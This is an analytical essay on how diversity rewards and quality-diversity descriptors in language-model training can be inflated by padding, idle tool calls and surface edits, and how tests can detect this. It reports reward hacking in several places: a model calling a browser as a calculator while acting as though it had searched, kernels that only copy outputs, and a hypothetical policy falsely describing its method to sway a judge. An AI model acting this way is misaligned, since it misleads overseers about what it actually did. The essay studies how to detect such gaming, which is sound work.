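Idle actions would be easier to exploit under the action-type reward, but Fu and colleagues report no step count for it. ALFWorld lets an agent look around or check what it is carrying, and each of these counts as its own action type. Adding one inventory check to a six-action solution to the spray bottle task moves its action-type descriptor by 0.165. If one of eight attempts added this check and the other seven used the original solution, the group's diversity would be 0.041, which is larger than TJPO's entire gain of 0.0285 on this measure.

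So a few harmless checks could produce a gain of this size, though there is no evidence that they did. The model trained on action types also varied more in the locations it visited, which inventory checks can't affect. Publishing the average number of looks and inventory checks per successful attempt would help show whether they caused the gain.

### When a usual route is blocked

A more practical test is whether the variety helps when an agent can't use its usual solution. Fu and colleagues chose 15 ALFWorld tasks in which the object was available from two kinds of place, such as a countertop and a shelf, and verified that either could lead to success. They then ruled out each kind of place in turn, which gave 30 cases, and ran eight attempts at each.

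In one version, the instructions listed places to avoid, and an attempt counted only if the agent finished the task without visiting them. In the other, the places were closed, but the agent had no warning. If it tried to use one, it lost a step and learned that the place was closed.

| Condition | GiGPO | TJPO, location reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Places forbidden by the user | 77.1% | 85.4% |
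| Places unavailable | 77.9% | 85.4% |

These gains are evidence that some of the added diversity was useful. Idle visits would not help an agent fetch an object from somewhere else. A change of favourite, like the move from the dresser to the toilet, would not help overall either, because the test blocked each kind of place in turn. An agent that had only swapped one habit for another would gain in half the cases and lose in the other half.

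The gains are 20 more successes out of 240 with forbidden places and 18 more with unavailable ones. They come from 15 tasks chosen because they had alternatives, and from one trained model for each method. The test used only the location reward, so we can't tell from it whether varied action types would help.

### Calls that only look like work

Training can produce misleading tool calls even without a diversity reward or an archive. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a behaviour that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1 and named calculator hacking. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched.

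Williams and colleagues class this behaviour as a new form of reward hacking but don't identify the reward that led to it. In samples of real ChatGPT conversations, an automated grader found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4. The behaviour is rare, though the rates are out of all responses, including those that needed no tools.

The call isn't entirely pointless, since the model may need the result of the calculation, but its apparent purpose is false. A descriptor that counted calls by tool would record a web visit, so an archive could classify the response as based on research.

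*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports calls that have no effect on the result. The model had to write custom kernels, which are programs for graphics processors, to replace standard operations. Reinforcement learning led to six kinds of reward hack. In one, the program ran the standard operation and then used a custom kernel only to copy the output. In another, custom kernels added zeros to the data or multiplied it by ones.

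These calls happen inside a program and are not an agent's tool calls, but they resemble the unused Gurobi model in the SDRL example, which could pass a check without contributing to the solution. There still seems to be no direct evidence about agents rewarded only for using tools.

### Deleting a call or changing its result

The simplest way to test whether a particular call mattered is to restore the environment to its starting state and replay all the other calls exactly as recorded. If the final state changes, the omitted call did something the solution needed.

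This version of the test doesn't recognize that calls can be useful for the information they provide. Suppose an agent used a search to find the file that contained the fault. The recorded edit already names that file, so it will work even without the search. Anyone using only this test would conclude that nearly every search and file read was idle.

To test whether an agent used the result of a tool call, an experimenter can delete the call and its result from the agent's history, or keep the call but change its result, for example by substituting a listing from another directory. The agent then chooses its later actions again from that point. If they stay the same, the agent probably wasn't using the result.

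| Call in a constructed repair | Delete it and replay the rest | Delete it and let the agent continue | Change its result and let the agent continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored directory listing | Same outcome | Same later actions | Same later actions |
| Search that finds the faulty file | Same outcome | Searches again, or edits the wrong file | Opens a different file |
| Installation of a missing library | Program fails | Meets an error, then installs it | May retry if the result reports an error |
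| Test run that passes | Same outcome | Submits the repair, or runs the test again | Returns to the repair if the test now fails |

Language models usually choose actions partly at random, so one changed continuation is weak evidence that a tool result mattered. The experimenter needs several continuations with the original tool result and several with the altered one. If the agent edits the same line in 18 of 20 original continuations and 17 of 20 altered ones, there is no sign that the result mattered. A fall from 18 to 6 would be strong evidence that it did. Testing every call in a 20-call trajectory this way would take 800 continuations, so testing a sample of calls is more practical.

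Calls can also be redundant with one another. If two searches return the same file name, deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both leaves the agent without the name. One solution is to delete calls one at a time and restore a call only if the outcome changes without it. In the example with ten listings, this would remove all ten and return the shares to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0).

### Replaying calls that depend on the outside world

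Resuming an agent's session is hard when its tools depend on websites, databases or files that have since changed. Williams and colleagues wanted to predict how a new model would behave before releasing it, so they used about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees and had a second language model supply the tool results.

The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of earlier calls and their results, and read-only network services. Another model then compared pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and picked the one it judged to be real. When the second model had none of these aids, the judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. When the second model had all of them, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

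They estimated rates of misbehaviour rather than testing individual calls, but the same tools would make deletion and replacement tests more practical. But a realistic simulated result can still be wrong. If the simulator makes up a file's contents, the agent may change course because of that error rather than because of the missing call.

Using a separate set of simulated chats, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, about a twentieth of the rate they later measured. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. An experimenter should therefore first replay a trajectory unchanged to check that the suspicious calls still appear.

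### Checks that matter only when something is wrong

A deletion test can make a precaution look like an idle action. Suppose an agent runs a test after every repair, and 5% of its repairs are wrong. In ten trajectories with one repair each, there is a 60% chance that every repair is right ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). Deleting the test runs would then change nothing, even though they are part of a sensible strategy.

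Changing the test result is more informative. If the agent sees a failed test and goes back to the repair, the check was real. If it submits the repair anyway, the check was probably for show. An agent may also reasonably rerun the test because the made-up failure doesn't fit the code. To avoid this mismatch, the experimenter can put a real fault into the code and see whether the agent finds and fixes it.

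A search that finds nothing presents a similar problem. In the spray bottle task, an agent that doesn't know where the bottle is has to look somewhere, so its stop at the countertop may be part of a search even though it looks idle in hindsight. Moving the bottle to the countertop would settle this. The stop was part of a search if the agent picks up the bottle there, and idle if it walks on to the toilet.

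Even a check that passes this test isn't worth repeating indefinitely. If a program's test always gives the same result for the same code, only the first run can reveal a fault. If the result varies by chance, a few more runs may be useful. A fixed penalty for each call applies equally to both cases and, like a penalty on length, would discourage useful checks along with useless ones.

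## Descriptors designed to ignore surface form

A penalty makes surface edits less rewarding. Another approach is to build a descriptor that surface edits don't change. Four designs attempt this, but some surface edits still change each descriptor.

| Design | Input | Output | Edits it removes | Edits that can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonicalisation | One program or equation | A standard form | Names, comments, layout | Dead code, equivalent rewrites |
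| Rejection filter | A candidate and stored solutions | Accept or reject | Near-copies | Heavier rewording or padding |
| Judge model | All attempts at one problem | Groups that share a strategy | Rewording, extra detail | False claims about the method |
| Learned similarity | Features of one solution | A short vector | Differences that people ignored in the training comparisons | Edits missing from those comparisons |

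### Canonicalisation

Canonicalisation rewrites solutions into a standard form before comparing them. For a program, a simple version parses the code into a syntax tree, which discards comments and blank lines, and then renames the variables in order of appearance. Both of these Python functions return the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(scores):
    # keep the best score so far
    best = scores[0]
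    for s in scores:
        if s > best:
            best = s
    return best

def pick(xs):
    top = xs[0]
    count = 0
    for x in xs:
        count += 1
        if not x <= top:
            top = x
    return top
```

After canonicalisation, they become:

```python
def f(v0):
    v1 = v0[0]
    for v2 in v0:
        if v2 > v1:
            v1 = v2
    return v1

def f(v0):
    v1 = v0[0]
    v2 = 0
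    for v3 in v0:
        v2 += 1
        if not v3 <= v1:
            v1 = v3
    return v1
```

The comment and the original names are gone, but only three of the first function's six lines match the second. The variable `count` is dead code, meaning it has no effect on the result, but it takes the name `v2`. The loop variable therefore becomes `v3`, and every line that uses the loop variable looks different.

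A better canonicaliser could delete `count`, because only its own update reads it. Other dead code is harder to recognise. A block that runs only if `n * n % 4 == 3` never runs for a whole number `n`, because a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4. A tool can safely delete the block only if it can prove this. No algorithm can find all dead code, or decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same result.

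Equivalent rewrites cause a similar problem. A rule that turned `not x <= top` into `x > top` would be correct for ordinary numbers but not for NaN, Python's value for an undefined number. When `x` is NaN, both `x <= top` and `x > top` are false, so `not x <= top` is true.

Replacing every variable with the same symbol would stop `count` from changing the other names, but it would also turn both `a - b` and `b - a` into `v - v`, although they give different answers.

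Some systems count features of the syntax tree instead of comparing whole trees. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a program-search system whose descriptors can include the number of loops, the number of operators and cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code). The two functions above have the same number of loops and the same complexity, but the second has more operators. Renaming changes none of these counts, but adding a loop whose result is never used changes at least two.

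Equations can also be put in a standard form. Moving every term to one side and fixing the sign of the first term makes $y = mx + b$ and $mx - y + b = 0$ identical. This would undo one of the rewrites that produced misleading distances in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Written explanations have no comparable standard form, so canonicalisation is much less useful for them.

### Filters that reject near-copies

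A rejection filter discards candidates that are too similar to stored solutions, but it doesn't assign candidates to cells.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used such a descriptor in Rainbow Teaming, a MAP-Elites search for varied prompts that expose safety failures in a language model. The archive has two axes, risk category and prompt style, each with ten values. The system chooses a target cell, then has a language model rewrite a stored prompt, the parent, to fit it. No classifier checks that the new prompt belongs there. Its label is therefore the category and style the system requested, and a near-copy of the parent could fill a new cell.

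The filter measures how much of the new prompt's wording matches its parent, using BLEU. With a threshold of 0.6, it discarded about 24% of the rewritten prompts. Samvelyan ran the search three times with the filter and three times without it:

| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (lower means less shared wording) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio (lower means less repetition) | 3.10 | 6.35 |
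| BERTScore (lower means less similar embeddings) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Prompts that exposed a failure | 92% | 99% |

Samvelyan explains that without the filter, the search reused highly effective prompts across several cells. This is some of the most direct evidence of near-copies spreading through an archive. The filter made the prompts more varied but slightly less successful.

The first two measures depend mainly on repeated wording, which the filter targets directly, so they would improve even if the search only paraphrased more. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, also improved, but nobody sorted the two archives by strategy.

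Comparing a candidate only with its parent can also miss copies of other prompts. Suppose prompt A produces a very different prompt B, and B then produces an exact copy of A for a third cell. The copy passes because it differs from B. Comparing it with the whole archive would detect the duplicate.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) evolves programs in several separate populations called islands. Before running a candidate, the system embeds the part of the code that the search can change and finds the most similar program on the same island. If the cosine similarity between the two exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model decides whether the candidate is meaningfully different.

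The language model isn't given candidates below the threshold, so it can prevent a useful program from being rejected but can't catch a reworded copy with a similarity of 0.94. In the earlier constructed example of padding, unrelated text would need to supply about a quarter of a candidate's embedding to lower its similarity with the unpadded original to 0.95. If the stored program also had padding, but with different text, the padding would need to supply only about 19% of each program's embedding. The filter would also miss copies on separate islands.

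Lange and colleagues tested the filter on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Rejecting candidates by embedding similarity improved the search substantially, while adding the language model helped only slightly. They conclude that embedding similarity is already an effective proxy for novelty.

That conclusion is reasonable for saving computation on this problem, but the test measured the quality of the best solution, not how many strategies survived. The language model also judged only the most similar candidates, so its small contribution is weak evidence of how well it would recognise reworded copies.

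Results on ten programming-contest problems suggest that programs can pass the filter without using a new algorithm. ShinkaEvolve started from another system's solutions and raised their scores by about 2.3% on average, but Lange and colleagues found that the revised solutions stayed algorithmically close to the originals.

### Starting with variety instead of filtering

LEVI handles near-copies differently, by repeatedly asking a language model for a starting program that differs from those before. It keeps even weak programs, because they may lead to parts of the search space that small edits to a strong program wouldn't reach.

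These programs also set the scale of the descriptor. LEVI places a fixed number of points in descriptor space, and each cell contains the descriptor values closest to one point. Tanveer argues that this makes a separate novelty filter unnecessary, because near-copies fall in occupied cells and the archive discards them.

This works only if near-copies have similar descriptors, and padding changes any descriptor that includes code length. LEVI limits the effect by standardising each value and passing it through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A program of average length gets 0.5, one three standard deviations longer gets 0.95, and one six standard deviations longer gets 0.998. Extreme padding therefore gains little more than moderate padding, which can still move a program to a different cell.

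LEVI can also describe programs by their running time or their scores on individual test cases. Renaming and dead code normally leave these scores unchanged, but adjusting a constant can change which test cases a program does well on, even if its algorithm stays the same.

If copies did fill many cells, they could also interfere with LEVI's search for new strategies. Periodically, LEVI groups the filled cells into clusters, takes the best program from each, and asks a larger language model for a program that doesn't belong to any of these families. If several of the programs it provides were padded versions of one algorithm, the model would have fewer distinct algorithms to work from.

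Tanveer reports that LEVI got the best score on six of seven computer-systems problems, for between a third and a seventh of what earlier runs by other systems cost. The scores don't show whether LEVI's archive held more strategies, because they cover only the best program on each problem and LEVI also changed which language models write the variants.

### A judge that groups solutions by strategy

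A judge model can compare the methods that solutions use, which is hard to do with a fixed formula. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, used one to train language models on mathematics, physics and medicine. Their example is the equation $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$. Two solutions that apply the quadratic formula use the same strategy, even if one shows more steps. Factoring the equation into $(x-2)(x-3) = 0$ is a different strategy.

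The policy makes eight attempts at each problem, and a larger model from the same family reads all eight together and sorts them into groups. Hu and colleagues say they prompt this model to ignore variable naming, algebraic rearrangement and verbosity. The mathematics prompt in their appendix gives a more general rule, which is to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are "completely distinct" and not to count differences in sub-steps or implementation details.

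The training method then gives more weight to rare strategies. If attempt $k$ belongs to a group of size $f_k$, its advantage is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{f_k^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $r_k$ is the attempt's reward for correctness, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much rarity matters. When $\alpha$ is 0, the formula reduces to ordinary GRPO.

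Suppose six of the eight attempts are correct, and the judge finds one common strategy and two rare ones. With $\alpha = 1$, the advantages are:

| Attempt | Group size | Ordinary GRPO | Weighted by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five correct, common strategy | 6 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| One correct, rare strategy | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| One wrong, common strategy | 6 | −1.73 | −0.29 |
| One wrong, another rare strategy | 1 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

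Multiplying the advantage by the weight has an important benefit over adding a diversity bonus. When all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, each has an advantage of 0 before weighting, and multiplying leaves it at 0. A padded or mislabelled solution therefore gains nothing on problems that the policy always solves, where an added bonus has the most influence.

In this example, the weighting also penalizes a failed attempt at a rare strategy six times as heavily as a failed attempt at the common one. This could make the policy less likely to try methods it can't yet use reliably.

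### Results of rewarding rare strategies

Hu and colleagues evaluated the trained models on competition mathematics (AIME), the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), competition physics and medical diagnosis. Their main measure is the share of problems solved at least once in a given number of attempts. They summarise it with AUC@64, which is roughly the average of that share as the number of attempts rises from 1 to 64. The AUC@64 results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

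| Training | AIME | HLE | Physics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.212 | 0.555 |
| GRPO without weighting | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.228 | 0.560 |
| GRPO weighted by rarity | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.236 | 0.564 |

The gains were largest in mathematics, while the gain in medicine was only 0.004, which could be due to chance. With up to 256 attempts, the weighted method still did better than unweighted GRPO on all four tests, but it only tied with the original model on HLE, at 0.291.

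They also trained Qwen3-8B and compared rarity weighting with DAPO and Forking Token, two training methods designed to preserve varied choices of individual words. On HLE, rarity weighting scored 0.217, DAPO 0.201 and Forking Token 0.205. On physics, the scores were 0.365, 0.361 and 0.354 respectively.

As with SDRL, the gains suggest the method preserved some useful variety, but they don't show how accurately the judge grouped the solutions. Hu and colleagues also report that the policy's word choices stayed less predictable than under ordinary GRPO, but varied wording alone could produce that result. A small comparison with strategies that people identified is more direct evidence of the judge's accuracy.

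### How a policy could influence the judge

The judge reads the policy's full explanation, so a false description of the method could affect the grouping. Suppose a solution counts cases one by one but opens by claiming to use a generating function, a technique that turns a counting problem into algebra. If the judge relies on this claim and gives the solution its own group, the solution's advantage in the example rises from 0.10 to 0.58. Training would then make the false opening more likely.

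As with strategy tags, the phrase would help less as it spread, but the policy could still gain by mixing false descriptions. The judge doesn't learn during training, so it wouldn't get better at discounting a phrase that misled it.

The judge sees all eight solutions together, so one solution could also affect how the judge groups the other seven, for example by claiming that they all use standard approaches. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can make grouping errors, but they don't test whether a policy can learn to cause them.

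An experimenter could test this by adding false method names to copies of known solutions and counting how often the judge moves them to new groups. Removing the explanation and showing the judge only the equations or code would hide many false claims, but it could also remove the reasoning that distinguishes two strategies.

Rainbow Teaming has a judge vote several times on which of two prompts is better, with the prompts in different orders, to reduce the effect of position. Repeated votes wouldn't help much against a false claim that the judge accepts every time.

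### Similarity learned from people

Another way to build a descriptor is to learn from people which differences matter. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called QDHF. An evaluator sees a reference solution and two others, then chooses the one more similar to the reference. QDHF uses these choices to learn a projection from a long list of features to a short vector, which becomes the descriptor.

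Let $z_1$ be the reference's vector, $z_2$ the vector of the solution judged more similar and $z_3$ that of the other. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)),$$

where $D$ is distance and $m$ is a margin. If $m = 1$ and the distances are 2 and 2.5, the loss is 0.5. It falls to 0 once the less similar solution is at least 1 unit farther from the reference than the more similar one.

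The projection can learn to ignore length if people consistently treat a short solution and its padded copy as alike. But the comparisons must include such copies, because if length never varies separately from strategy in the training data, the loss doesn't penalize the projection for relying on length.

A search can also produce new kinds of solution after training begins. QDHF therefore collects comparisons and updates the projection four times during the search, then rebuilds the archive with the new descriptor. New comparisons could cover surface edits that appeared since the last update, if the evaluator recognised them.

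Despite the method's name, no person made comparisons during the reported searches. For a robot arm and a maze, Ding and colleagues simulated the answers from true positions. For images, they used DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements of similarity. The robot-arm results show how well the method recovered a known descriptor, the position of the arm's tip:

| Descriptor used in the search | Positions found during the search | Positions kept in the final archive |
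|---|---|---|
| True position | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| QDHF | 77.3% | 59.9% |
| QDHF with 20% of answers reversed | 70.6% | 37.9% |
| Trained only on random initial solutions | 62.7% | 34.1% |
| Best archive result without similarity judgements | 56.2% | 20.3% |

The last row comes from AURORA, which compresses the data without using any judgements and so tends to preserve whatever varies most. In a collection of texts or programs, that could easily be length. QDHF, using simulated answers, did much better, and updating the projection during the search helped considerably.

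The reversed answers were random errors, so this experiment doesn't test consistent errors. If people mistook longer solutions for different ones, for example, the projection could learn that mistake.

Ding and colleagues chart how accurately the projection predicted held-out comparisons but don't state the numbers in the text. They report that higher accuracy was associated with a higher QD-score on the robot-arm task. Because the answers to these comparisons were simulated, the accuracy doesn't measure how well QDHF would match people's judgements of strategies.

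In a blind comparison of the final images across 100 prompts, people judged QDHF's set more diverse in 66.7% of responses and favoured the other set, random outputs selected for how well they matched the prompt, in 24.8%. QDHF's variety was less apparent in images of an urban downtown, which Ding and colleagues attribute to DreamSim's poor performance on cityscapes.

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes another method that learns a descriptor from human feedback and uses it with MAP-Elites. Its descriptors matched human requirements more closely than those learned from data alone.

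### Merging real strategies

The robot-arm results also show that a descriptor can lose solutions by treating different ones as the same. QDHF found solutions in 77.3% of the true position cells, but its final archive covered only 59.9%. The learned descriptor had put some different positions in one cell, where MAP-Elites kept only the higher-scoring solution. The loss was larger in the maze, where QDHF reached 51.3% of the position cells but its final archive covered 27.2%.

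All four designs can cause this kind of loss. A canonicaliser that expands every product would turn $(x-2)(x-3) = 0$ back into $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$, removing the line that shows a solution used factoring. A judge that ignores sub-steps could count two proofs as the same when they share an overall plan but differ in their crucial idea.

A similarity filter could discard a program whose strategy is new but whose code differs from an earlier program's by a single line. Hill climbing accepts a change only if it improves the solution, while simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a dead end. Changing one condition in a 300-line program can turn one method into the other. The two versions' embeddings would probably be very similar, so ShinkaEvolve's second check by a language model could be useful here.

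Making a filter stricter removes more copies but also more strategies. Suppose a search produces 80 reworded copies and 20 new strategies:

| Filter | Copies kept | New strategies kept | New strategies as a share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 40 | 19 | 32% |
| Strict | 4 | 12 | 75% |

The strict filter leaves a cleaner archive but loses seven more strategies. It would look better on the false novelty rate because that rate is computed only over pairs that the descriptor labels as different. Finding the lost strategies requires checking solutions that the descriptor merged or the filter rejected.

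Ding and colleagues could measure the loss because they also stored solutions in a second archive organised by true position. Programs and written solutions usually have no true descriptor. An experimenter can instead save a random sample of discarded candidates, along with the stored solutions that displaced them, and ask people whether each pair uses the same strategy.

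## Automatic tests for inflated diversity

Asking people to compare solutions is slow because an archive of 120 policies contains 7,140 pairs. Several tests can reveal inflated diversity without human labels by editing the stored policies, measuring them in a second way or running them again.

### Applying surface edits to the whole archive

An invariance test checks whether a descriptor stays the same when only surface features change. The experimenter edits every archived policy without changing its strategy, recomputes the descriptors and counts the cells that are still filled. The most useful edits give all policies the same surface features, such as one layout and no text after the final answer. The edits can also include normalising the syntax trees of programs and removing agents' tool calls that a deletion test has shown to have no effect.

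Suppose an archive has 120 filled cells, and the experimenter tries two edits:

| Edit applied to every policy | Filled cells | Share of cells lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0% |
| Remove padding | 96 | 20% |
| Use one layout | 90 | 25% |
| Both | 45 | 62.5% |

Applying both edits removes 75 cells, so 62.5% of the apparent coverage depended on surface features. Testing the edits separately would have suggested a much smaller problem, because two copies of a strategy that differ in both length and layout stay in separate cells when only one difference is removed.

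The 45 remaining cells may contain more or fewer than 45 strategies, because some policies may still differ only in surface features that the edits missed, and some cells may combine several strategies. In the earlier 48-cell example, the descriptor recorded only report length, format and the number of tool calls. Standardising all three would leave one filled cell whether the archive contained one strategy or six. The test would show that coverage depended on surface features, but not how many strategies the archive contained.

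A descriptor that puts every policy in the same cell would also pass an invariance test. The experimenter should therefore include pairs with known differences, such as merge sort and quicksort, and check that they stay in separate cells. The experimenter should also check that each program gives the same outputs before and after an edit, although this won't reveal every change of method. For example, a language model asked to shorten a solution might replace its method with a simpler one that gives the same outputs.

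Adding random padding to policies tests how easily the descriptor can be gamed. If 90 of the 120 policies move to another cell when padded, the descriptor is easy to game, but the search may not have exploited this weakness. Removing padding from the stored policies shows how much of the existing coverage depended on padding.

### Predicting the descriptor from length

A quicker check measures how well length or call count predicts the descriptor. The experimenter can fit a regression on some of the archived policies and test it on the rest. The result is often reported as $R^2$, the share of the descriptor's variation that the prediction explains. If $R^2$ rises from 0.1 for policies from the start of the search to 0.7 for policies from the end, the search has probably spread out along length or something closely related to it.

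Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, report a related check on their system QD-LLM, which evolves short sequences of vectors that steer a language model. For programs, its descriptor combines a compressed text embedding with three explicit features: the number of lines, cyclomatic complexity and a label for one of four programming styles. They measured how much information the embedding shared with the explicit features, on a scale where 0 means none, and found a value of 0.08 on HumanEval, a set of Python problems.

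The embedding therefore contained little information about the explicit features. But the descriptor also included the number of lines, so padding a program could still move it to another cell.

A strong relationship with length doesn't prove gaming, because some strategies need more text or more calls. Suppose six repairs use two strategies:

| Strategy | Lengths in tokens | Descriptor value |
|---|---|---|
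| Correct the line named in the error message | 250, 300, 350 | 1 |
| Write a new test to isolate the fault | 850, 900, 950 | 2 |

A straight line fitted to these six points gives an $R^2$ of 0.98. A common way to control for length is to subtract the value the line predicts, but here that shrinks a real difference between the strategies from an average of 1 to about 0.02.

Padding the solutions avoids this mistake. If the first strategy's descriptor stays at 1 when padding lengthens its text from 300 to 900 tokens, length isn't causing the difference and there is nothing to correct. If the descriptor rises to 2, length alone can produce the difference.

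### Measuring diversity in a second way

A search can exploit errors in its own descriptor, so one test is to check diversity with a second measure that the search didn't use and that is less likely to have the same errors. If diversity rises on the first measure but not on the second, gaming is one possible explanation. Lee and colleagues used approach counts as the second measure when they retested models trained with diversity rewards.

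The second measure has to be separate from the search. Guo and colleagues report that 23% of the cells in QD-LLM's archive held recursive programs, in which a function calls itself, compared with 8% for an earlier method. They describe this as meaningful algorithmic diversity. In a manual check of 200 programs, the style classifier was right 93.5% of the time, which supports their claim. But the classifier also supplied part of the search descriptor, and it recognises recursion by looking for a self-call, so one that never runs might be enough to change the label.

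Hedayatian and Nikolaidis provide a better example with AutoQD, which learns its descriptor from the situations a robot encounters and the actions it takes. After the search, they placed AutoQD's policies in a new archive organised by hand-designed descriptors, mostly the share of time each foot touches the ground. AutoQD had a higher QD-score on all six tasks than a search that had used these descriptors from the start. On the four-legged Ant robot, it scored about 3.61 million against 1.83 million. This is good evidence that AutoQD found variety beyond its own descriptor.

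They also calculated a separate diversity score from a new set of random features. This protects against policies that exploit particular features in the original set, but not against a weakness common to all features of that kind, because the new features summarise the same situations and actions.

### EliteReplay and database queries

*ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) uses one measure to search for varied solutions and another to evaluate them. Its method, EliteReplay, trains a language model to turn questions into SQL database queries. The method is designed to preserve the variety that reinforcement learning often reduces.

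Before training, a MAP-Elites search collects correct queries from the base model. The search descriptor has two parts. A second language model assigns each query one of 24 approach labels, such as "existence check" or "sort and limit". A program then records structural features, including whether the query combines tables with a join or contains a smaller query (a subquery). Each question has its own archive, and a query can replace another in the same cell only if it is shorter. This rule removes padding within a cell, but it doesn't stop padding from moving a query to a new cell.

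The search generated 72,000 candidates for 1,000 questions, of which 38,139 were correct. The number of filled cells rose from 1,132 after the initial sampling to 2,708. During training, EliteReplay combines GRPO with a small replay loss, which encourages the model to keep producing 1,500 of the archived queries:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.95\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

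For evaluation, Moussa and colleagues classified each query by its syntax tree instead of its approach label. They recorded features such as joins, subqueries, set operations and sorting with a limit. Superficial differences, such as the short names a query gives to tables, don't affect the classification. Two queries with the same structural description count as one strategy.

### Counting correct strategies with U@k

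The usual measure of success over several attempts is pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in $k$ attempts. A model can score well on pass@k by using the same method every time. Moussa and colleagues therefore also report U@k, the expected number of different correct strategies in $k$ attempts. If a model makes $n$ attempts at question $x$, and $c_s$ of them are correct and use strategy $s$, then

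$$\mathrm{U@}k(x) = \sum_s \left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that a random choice of $k$ attempts misses strategy $s$. Suppose a model makes four attempts, of which two are correct with strategy A, one is correct with strategy B and one is wrong. A random pair includes A with probability $1 - 1/6 = 0.83$ and B with probability $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$. U@2 is the sum, 1.33. Pass@2 is 1, because every pair contains at least one correct answer.

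The main experiments used 128 attempts per question. When $k$ equals $n$, U@k is the number of different correct strategies that appeared, so a strategy used once counts as much as one used 100 times. U@128 is therefore sensitive to rare strategies, but also to odd variations that appear only once.

The table gives results for BIRD, a set of questions about real-world databases. MaxRL, the strongest baseline, is a training method that gives more weight to hard questions. The version with random replay used 1,500 correct queries from ordinary sampling in place of the archive, with the same budget of 72,000 candidates.

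| Training | Pass@128 | U@128 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 73.7% | 6.2 |
| GRPO with random replay | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| EliteReplay | 74.8% | 9.1 |

EliteReplay and MaxRL solved almost the same share of questions, but EliteReplay used 9.1 correct strategies per question and MaxRL used 6.2. Extra correct answers are unlikely to explain the difference, because EliteReplay's single-attempt accuracy was 52.5%, within the baselines' range of 52% to 56%. EliteReplay also kept 62% of the base model's correct strategies, while the baselines kept 34% to 39%.

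The gap was larger on Spider, a test with databases that weren't in the model's training data. EliteReplay had a U@128 of 9.4, compared with 5.3 for the strongest baseline.

### Shared features in the two measures

The search descriptor and the evaluation measure aren't fully independent, because both use the structure of SQL. A search that exploited a feature they share could raise measured diversity on both.

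Example queries from Moussa and colleagues show how this could happen. One BIRD question asks which away team scored the most goals. One query finds the highest number of away goals and selects the matching team. Another does the same, then sorts the results by away goals and keeps only the first. The sorting does nothing because all the results have the same number of away goals, and the limit matters only if several matches tie for the most away goals. Most people would probably say the two queries use the same method.

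The evaluation counts the two queries as different strategies. The search descriptor also records sorting with a limit, so the archive could store both, and training could encourage the model to keep producing them.

Random replay raised U@128 from 3.0 to 7.4 with queries collected by ordinary sampling, so the search descriptor couldn't have influenced which queries the model generated. The archive search added another 1.7 strategies, and the shared features could have inflated this part of the gain the most. Some redundant clauses probably also appear in ordinary samples, so even 7.4 may overcount the methods.

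A more independent measure could use the execution plan, the list of operations the database carries out to answer a query. Two queries written differently can have the same plan. But plans also change with the size of the tables, so this measure would have weaknesses too.

### Covering both meanings of an ambiguous question

Another approach is to test whether the variety is useful, as in the ALFWorld test with blocked places. Moussa and colleagues used 500 questions from AmbiQT, each with two valid interpretations. For example, to answer a question about the average earnings of poker players, a query could calculate the average from individual earnings or retrieve an average already stored in the database.

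A model covers a question if at least one of its 128 queries gives the right result for each interpretation:

| Model | Questions with both interpretations covered |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 4.2% |
| Best trained baseline | 14.2% |
| EliteReplay | 27.0% |
| Base model | 37.0% |

EliteReplay covered nearly twice as many questions as the best trained baseline. Redundant sorting can't explain this gain, because it doesn't change which interpretation an answer fits. But the base model covered 10 percentage points more, so training still lost some useful variety.

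AmbiQT tests whether a model's queries cover the different meanings of a question, not whether they use different methods. If a question could refer to either of two columns, the two correct queries might have the same structure. U@k would count them as one strategy, while AmbiQT would require both.

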